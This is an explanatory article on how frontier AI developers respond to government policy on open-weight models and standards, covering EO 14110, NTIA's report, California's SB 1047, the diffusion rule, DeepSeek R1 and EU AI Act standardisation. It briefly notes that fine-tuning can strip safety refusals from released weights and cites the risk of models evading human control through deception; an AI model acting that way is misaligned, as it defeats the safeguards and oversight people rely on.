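# How frontier AI developers respond to government policy on open-weight models and technical standards

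## Open-weight models, technical standards and who makes the rules

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a chatbot. Since 2021, governments in the United States, the European Union and China have had to decide whether developers may publish powerful models for download and which technical requirements AI systems must meet. These decisions matter most to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of these companies make their money by selling access to closed models, others give models away and earn their money elsewhere, and several do both.

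### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the output improves. The result is an ordinary but large computer file. Ergo, a model for programming and office work that Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up about 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory entry for the model, lists a download of that size and a 626-gigabyte version with more coarsely rounded weights.

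*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with contributions from over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to AI models. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, users reach it through a single application. At the third, other companies' software can send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also offer the fourth level, where customers can fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples without receiving the weights. Open weights are the fifth level. The last two add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

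Company announcements and news reports often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. Source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the finished program. The equivalent of source code would be the recipe, meaning the training data and the code that turned the data into weights. For that reason the Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the usual definition of open-source software, requires in *The Open Source AI Definition* that open-source weights come with the code and with information about the data. Hardly any well-known model qualifies, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe. The exceptions come mostly from research groups. Lambert (2026), who helped to build Ai2's OLMo, gives it and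 EleutherAI's Pythia as examples in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. An outsider with only the weights can run a model and alter it, but cannot retrain it from scratch or check what went into it.

### What release changes

Open weights mainly give users more control. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A company can fine-tune a model for legal drafting, or for a language the developer ignored. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires and an API does not allow. A downloaded copy also keeps working if the developer raises its prices or closes down.

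However, running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so many users still rent them from a hosting company. The downloads reflect this. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on a 2026 survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the subject of almost all the policy disputes, account for 1%.

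A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its means of control. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate filters, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are included in the released weights. Anyone with some skill and enough computing power can train them away, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. The developer also can't correct a fault for every user at once, as the operator of a service can. It can only publish a better version and hope that people install it.

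The developer also cannot take the model back after releasing it. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and pass it on. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision.

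Supporters of open weights and developers of closed models agree that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, concedes the lack of control. Anthropic, which sells closed models, made the same point that month while denying that it wanted a ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

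People disagree about how much harm follows from releasing a model's weights. Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and models. If a model of similar ability is already on thousands of computers, releasing another may add little risk. Bengio and colleagues note that this test has a weakness, because a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

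### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it from imitation, because others can train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. For example, a bank that wants a cheap model to sort customers' complaints could send 50,000 complaints to a large model and train a small model on the answers until it gives much the same ones. The small model could then do that one job almost as well for a fraction of the price, without the bank ever seeing the large model's weights.

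The dispute over distillation is about permission, and nobody in it objects to the technique itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. In the same text, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning.

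Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations that month against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The models they accuse Moonshot of distilling include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use, so distilling that model, at least, is hard to describe as theft.

### Who sells access and who gives weights away

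Anthropic has the simplest commercial position among the large developers. It sells access to Claude, and its main models are all closed. Strong free models compete with Claude, and distilled copies of Claude are a greater competitive threat. This commercial interest is a reason to assess the evidence for Anthropic's safety arguments separately, though it does not make those arguments wrong.

Most of the AI that OpenAI and Google sell also runs on closed models, GPT and Gemini. Both companies publish the weights of smaller models, which take few sales from their leading ones. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open weights since 2019, and Google has its Gemma series. Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service and has published the weights of its own small Phi models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, released older versions of its Grok model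 for download while selling access to newer ones.

Meta has reversed its position on open weights twice. Its Llama models made it the best-known American publisher of open weights, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a clean break with Llama. Meta returned to open models in August. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported the release of Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, a plan to open Muse Spark 1.2, and a 6,500-word essay in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. The essay set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), had lobbied the US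 government for help against large-scale distillation.

Meta has a business reason to offer its models cheaply or for free. It can fund them from advertising, as the newsletter article *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes, while some of its rivals depend on subscriptions and API fees. Cheap or free models therefore hurt those rivals more than they hurt Meta. Lambert connects this to an old idea in the software industry, that a company profits when the things its customers need alongside its own product become cheap.

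The same logic applies to companies that sell computing. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with its own Trainium chips. Amazon charges customers who run the free model on its cloud and also sells access to Claude there, so it earns money whether customers choose open-weight or closed models. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes the Nemotron models. NVIDIA and its competitor AMD each put more than 200 new model collections on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and many of them were tuned to the maker's own chips.

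Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM, and models from DeepSeek and MiniMax. The main European developer of open-weight models is the French company Mistral. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company put Large 4 on Hugging Face in October 2026.

Licences show how some of these companies hope to be paid. DeepSeek uses a standard licence that permits nearly everything. Moonshot requires hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3, and Meta has a similar clause for the open version of Muse Spark. Ordinary users pay nothing. As Lambert notes, it is uncertain whether such conditions would hold up in court, since courts have tested few of them.

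The better open-weight models are, the more sellers of closed models stand to lose. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had stronger private models, so the true gap could be larger.

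A single index also hides large differences between tasks. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on a test of software engineering, slightly above the 75.2 of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific computing, Kimi scored 35.7 and Claude scored 70.2. A customer with routine programming work may therefore have little reason to pay for a closed model, while a research laboratory may have good reason to.

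### Laws, standards and promises

Governments can use several instruments to get developers to test their models or keep some of them off the internet. These instruments differ in who writes them and what happens to companies that ignore them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Fines, orders or other penalties, through a regulator or the courts |
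| Agency rule | A government agency, using powers that a law gives it | Penalties under that law, though a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's powers |
| Technical standard | A committee of experts, many of them from companies | Usually no penalty in itself; the company may lose a certificate, a contract or a legal advantage |
| Code of practice | A regulator or experts it appoints, after consulting companies and others | Usually no penalty under the code itself; the company must show in another way that it obeys the law behind the code |
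| Voluntary commitment | The company, alone or with others, often at a government's request | Damage to its reputation, and possibly action by a consumer-protection authority if the promise misled customers |

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, test methods or management procedures, usually by consensus. Some standards are quite general. IEC/ISO 31010, which Tse and colleagues draw on, describes ways to assess risk in any industry. Following a standard is normally optional until a law or contract relies on it. In the European Union, for instance, a company that follows certain officially cited standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. China makes some of its national standards compulsory and only recommends others.

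The same requirement can take several of these forms in turn. A company promises to test its models before release, a committee later specifies how to test them, and a legislature may then make the testing mandatory. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. In early 2026, most such measures for frontier AI were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

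Developers also set rules through private contracts. A licence binds whoever downloads the weights, and terms of service bind whoever uses an API. Anthropic's complaint about distillation rests partly on its terms of service. If users breach them, the company can close their accounts or sue, but they face no government penalty for the breach, which helps to explain why Anthropic has asked governments to intervene.

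Five bodies come up again and again in this field:

- ISO and IEC, two international organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees, publish worldwide AI standards through a joint committee.
- CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, write the standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance and has no power to fine AI companies.
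- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests advanced models and works with their developers; its name was the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by November 2026 its acronym was CAISSI.
- TC260 is the Chinese national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it drafts many of the country's technical requirements for AI.

These bodies have left much about open weights unsettled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice and regulation in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model. TC260 has recommended that developers and open-source communities work together more closely on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses. The framework that Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November 2026 gives more detailed advice for each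 stage from planning a model to the period after its release, but no other company has to follow it.

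## 2023 to 2025: the United States moves from possible limits on open models to support for them

In October 2023 the US government began to ask whether it should limit the release of powerful open-weight models. By July 2025 it was encouraging companies to release more of them. It did not ban the publication of weights at any point in that period. The change began under the Biden administration, which advised against restrictions before Donald Trump returned to office.

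### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data, mostly without human labelling, and are useful in many contexts. To meet the definition, a model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easily modified to perform well at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

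The phrase about easy modification matters for open weights. The definition applied whether or not a model had safeguards, so a developer could not avoid it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on these models. Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the Department of Commerce set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

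Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs take longer because they are less efficient.

A company could still publish its weights once it had reported on them. Biden left the question of whether to restrict publication to a separate consultation. His executive order, published in the Federal Register, acknowledged that publishing weights could greatly help innovation but could also endanger security, for instance because users can strip out a model's safeguards. It gave the Department of Commerce 270 days to recommend a policy.

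### Monitoring instead of restriction

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA received 332 public comments and in July 2024 published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which advised against restricting open weights for the time being. NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

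NTIA reached this view by considering only marginal risk, which it defined strictly. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same kind, and greater than the risk from existing technology such as search engines and smaller AI models. Future releases also had to add risk beyond that of models already in circulation, because a restriction can do little about files that people have already downloaded.

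Few risks clearly met all three conditions in mid-2024. NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than a user could get from the internet. It also doubted that information was the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The extra risk of cyberattacks was unclear, partly because attackers could already download capable hacking tools for free.

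Restrictions had fairly clear drawbacks. They would make it harder for outside researchers to study models, including for safety, and might drive talent and investment abroad. They would achieve little if other countries kept publishing open models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. A rule for large models would also miss some of the worst existing harm, because people were already making sexual abuse imagery of children with open image models far below ten billion parameters.

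This is a reasonable case for waiting, but NTIA itself pointed out a weakness in it. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive only after somebody has published it. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If the best closed models gain a dangerous ability, open ones will probably have it some months or years later, and the government can use the interval to act. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to measure it. For the same reason, it recommended audits of the most capable closed models, even though its report was about open ones. Raschka later measured a gap of about three months, which leaves a government little time to gather evidence, agree on a rule and enforce it.

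NTIA used the example of a model that helps someone build a weapon to show how monitoring could lead to a decision. Officials would track how much training a user needs, from a doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult, and where the user can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. If the training or materials became easier to obtain, or less training was needed, officials would consider stronger measures. For the most serious cases, NTIA kept open the option of licensing models before release or prohibiting the publication of weights. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. In its fact sheet on the report, NTIA (2024) emphasized openness and described its advice as support for making powerful models widely available.

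### What 10²⁶ operations means

A week before NTIA published its advice, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, at that time the largest open-weight model from a major American company. It makes a good test of the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from counting the work for each token. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

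Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of this size.

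The same formula, with the figures that the developers published, gives these estimates:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

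Such a threshold is attractive because a company can apply it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But it is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities. Llama 3 8B did better than Llama 2 70B on a number of tests, as NTIA noted, although it has about a ninth of the parameters and took slightly less compute to train. Only Llama 2 70B was large enough to meet Biden's definition. As developers find more efficient methods, the models that fall below any fixed threshold become more capable each year.

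Compute is also a poor guide to the capabilities of specialised models. Some tools for designing proteins or DNA had only hundreds of millions of parameters, which helps to explain the lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The figure for the original training also excludes later improvements. Someone can make a model more capable at little cost by fine-tuning it for a dangerous task, connecting it to other software or letting it work longer on each answer. NTIA therefore accepted compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but wanted other measures alongside it.

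### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was collecting comments, California's legislature was working on a much stricter bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, so Llama 3.1 405B would have been too small to be covered.

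The bill required the developer of a covered model to write and publish a safety protocol, test the model, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 onward. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, or other harms on that scale. The bill made an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training compute (up to $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold), and up to 30% for later violations.

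The difficult question for open weights was who would be responsible for modified copies. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. Most other copies, including unmodified ones and ones built into other software, counted as "derivatives" of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor the derivatives caused critical harm.

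For fine-tuning that used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill's definition of a derivative mentioned only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out cheaper fine-tuning, which is the most common kind. This looks like a drafting mistake. The omission would not have helped developers much, because the safety protocol had to address every kind of later modification, expressly including the removal of safeguards.

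The shutdown requirement most alarmed supporters of open models. An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to switch off a covered model and all its derivatives. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by Meta and IBM, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that no developer can do this once other people have downloaded the weights. The legislature revised the bill, and in the final version both the shutdown requirement and the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

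That settled the objection about shutdown, but not the one about liability. A company can add safeguards to a closed model after release, but a company that publishes weights has to anticipate how others will use them. The same duty of reasonable care was therefore more demanding for open developers than for closed ones. This difference can be defended because open release also carries more risk, but it meant the bill was not neutral between the two.

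### What the developers said about the bill

Meta, which had the most to lose as a publisher of weights, made this argument most directly. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, one of its senior privacy executives, wrote to Wiener. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes complaints about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Sherman had a point about standards, because there were no agreed tests for the dangers the bill listed, and government and industry were still working out which to use. Meta also argued that developers would publish less if they feared being held responsible for everything others did with their code. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open release.

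Google claimed California's AI bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The companies' formal positions were milder than their letters. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". The article also reports that every major developer, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a trade group that did.

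OpenAI and Anthropic set out their final positions on the bill on 21 August 2024, and they disagreed. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, mainly on the ground that national security is a federal matter. In its letter, OpenAI applied the same argument to open weights, saying that the balance between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, which states do not set. OpenAI also praised the voluntary commitments it had already made to the White House.

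Anthropic (2024) believed that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had earlier offered support only if the legislature changed the bill, mainly by removing a proposed state division that would have written detailed guidance and enforced it before any harm occurred. The legislature removed the division but kept some of its powers elsewhere. Anthropic most liked the requirement that companies publish safety plans and be honest about following them, since nothing at the time stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred. Anthropic did not discuss open weights in its letter.

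These positions only partly follow from what the companies sell. Meta's objection fits its business at the time. But OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on the bill, even though both sold access to closed models and both would have had to comply. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so complying would have been easier for it, but by Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google had such policies too.

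Members of Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited NTIA's advice to monitor open models as an argument against it, and warned that companies might not release models in California.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its thresholds. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom 2024). He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on where a system was used, or on whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Even a large model doing trivial work would have faced strict requirements.

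The first objection matches what NTIA had written about compute. But it is a reason to regulate more models, and most of the bill's opponents wanted fewer rules. The second objection does not deal well with misuse, because rules for high-risk settings such as regulated hospitals or banks would not cover someone who wants help with a weapon and uses the model elsewhere. The veto message did not mention open weights, although much of the public argument had been about them.

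Newsom rejected the idea that California should leave the subject to the federal government, and asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which his office presented as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law.

During the campaign over California's SB 1047, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese models took the lead within months anyway. California regulation was clearly not what put them ahead, though the bill could still have done harm if it had passed.

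### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Department of Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Most of the rule limited how many advanced AI chips each country could buy, but it also placed model weights under export control for the first time. A company needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Foreign customers could still use the model through an API, because API access does not transfer the weights.

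The department exempted published weights because American export controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can obtain, and because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model, regardless of their training compute, because there was no point in restricting a model when a better one was freely available.

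Under the exemption, a company that might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could publish them worldwide without one. The exemption was more sensible in practice than it might seem, because no known open-weight model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a licence. But it meant that the government's strongest control on weights applied only to companies that were already trying to keep them secret.

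The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, Trump's Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department objected that the rule was burdensome and damaged relations with countries it had put in a second tier. It did not object to the exemption for open weights.

### DeepSeek R1

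On 20 January 2025, Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and released its weights under the permissive MIT licence. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, a closed model only a few months old, on tests of mathematics and programming.

An American compute threshold could do little about a model like R1. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the formula above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The further training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively few operations. On 27 January NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had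 assumed.

Supporters of open models took the event as proof that limits on American releases would only leave open models to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that controls on chip exports now mattered even more, because a company that could do this much with limited hardware would do even more with plenty of it. The two views are compatible, and the Trump administration later adopted parts of both.

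The effect on OpenAI was quick. On 31 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote while answering questions on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority.

### What developers asked of the 2025 Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House asked for suggestions and received more than 10,000, including one from each of the large developers in March 2025.

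None of the four largest developers asked for a ban on American open-weight models. Meta focused its submission on open models, calling them essential to winning the race with China and opposing export controls on them. Google gave the subject much less attention. OpenAI treated open weights mainly as a Chinese threat. It described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, compared it to the telecommunications company Huawei, and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that endanger privacy and security.

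Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. It concluded that the government should be able to test powerful models, both foreign and domestic, for national security risks.

The companies were closer together on standards and testing, though they wanted different things from the government. Anthropic asked it to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the testing body inside NIST that Trump's officials were then reconsidering, and to develop better evaluation methods. OpenAI also saw a use for a federal testing body, as a single point of contact for companies. It proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return, and counted 781 state AI bills that year. Google also wanted a national framework in place of state rules, and asked the government to promote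 industry-led technical standards through ISO. Meta had already told Wiener that mandatory testing was premature while nobody agreed on the tests.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disagreed openly about the diffusion rule, which had not yet been rescinded. Anthropic wanted the rule's limits on chips tightened. Google complained that the rule put an unfair burden on American cloud companies. OpenAI proposed keeping the country tiers but moving more countries into the favoured group if they committed to American AI.

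### The plan, gpt-oss and Meta's second thoughts

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with an introduction signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. One section encourages open-source and open-weight AI. Most of its arguments are the familiar ones about sensitive data, academic research and independence from suppliers. The newer argument is geopolitical. If businesses and universities around the world adopt certain open models as their standard, the plan calls for those models to be American and "founded on American values".

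The plan's practical measures were modest. It promised researchers and start-ups better access to computing power and assigned NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had proposed monitoring such models for signs of danger. The plan kept some of that work. It called for CAISI (formerly the AI Safety Institute) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. But it set no threshold at which the government would consider restricting weights, and it let developers choose between open and closed release.

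Meta therefore got more of what it wanted on open weights than any other developer, though Anthropic and OpenAI could also count the role for CAISI as a gain. It is hard to know how much the companies' submissions contributed. Trump's officials had their own reasons to favour open models, and the release of R1 had strengthened the case for competing with China before any of the companies made a submission.

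Two weeks later, on 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Altman had announced an open-weight model on 31 March, so the plan can't have caused the decision, though the timing suited the White House. OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In July Altman explained that the company needed time for more safety tests because it could not undo the release. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that the fine-tuned version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

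The reasons OpenAI gave for releasing gpt-oss closely matched those in the plan: access for people and organisations with little money, control over one's own data, and the spread of AI built in the United States on democratic values. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since many developers were already using free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. With gpt-oss, it could offer them an American alternative without giving away the models it made money from.

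Meta was moving the other way, toward closed models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward". In February 2025 the company adopted a safety framework under which it would hold back high-risk models. On 30 July 2025, a week after the plan appeared, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave safety as the reason. Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with its rivals, and a company that expects to build one of the best models has more to lose by giving it away. A little over eight months after the letter, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

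## 2021 to 2026: how standards bodies write the European Union's AI requirements

In 2024 Meta complained that California wanted developers to meet standards that did not exist. The European Union deliberately took the risk of legislating before the standards were written when it passed its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and relies on two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the technical detail. Most of that detail was still missing two years later, and the EU postponed the requirements.

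An AI system can count as high-risk if the Act lists its purpose as sensitive, as it does for hiring, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment. General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude fall under separate rules, for which a code of practice currently serves in place of standards. But a frontier developer's customers may well build high-risk systems on its models. A recruitment company that used Claude, or a downloaded copy of Qwen, to rank job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

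### Presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into laws, and standards organisations have described how to meet them. The standards they write for this purpose at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, companies that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means they are assumed to meet the law unless authorities show otherwise.

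A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, but this can be expensive. The provider of a facial recognition system, for example, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, sets a similar rule for products with high-risk AI components. Where product law lets manufacturers that follow standards assess their own products, makers of these products can do so only if they have also applied standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

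If the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Companies that follow these get the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026, with the standards long overdue, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no current plans for common specifications and might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It valued the consensus between industry and society that a committee can reach. That is a fair reason, but the Commission's reluctance to use the fallback means it puts little pressure on a slow committee.

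### EN 18286 from request to citation

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission asked for it in May 2023, before the Act was final, as part of a larger request covering the main duties of high-risk providers, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on their progress and on how they had involved small companies and civil society. The Commission replaced the request with an amended version in 2025.

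The two organisations gave the job to JTC 21, a joint AI committee they had set up in June 2021. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. The draft on quality management came from Working Group 2, whose convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms.

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. Each national body has "mirror committees" that follow the European work, comment on drafts and decide how the country will vote. At DIN, the German body, a group for "foundational standards and conformity" does this for the draft standard EN 18286, according to DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A multinational company can often join mirror committees in several countries, which a small charity can rarely afford.

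Members did not approve the quality management project until October 2024, seventeen months after the Commission's request, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

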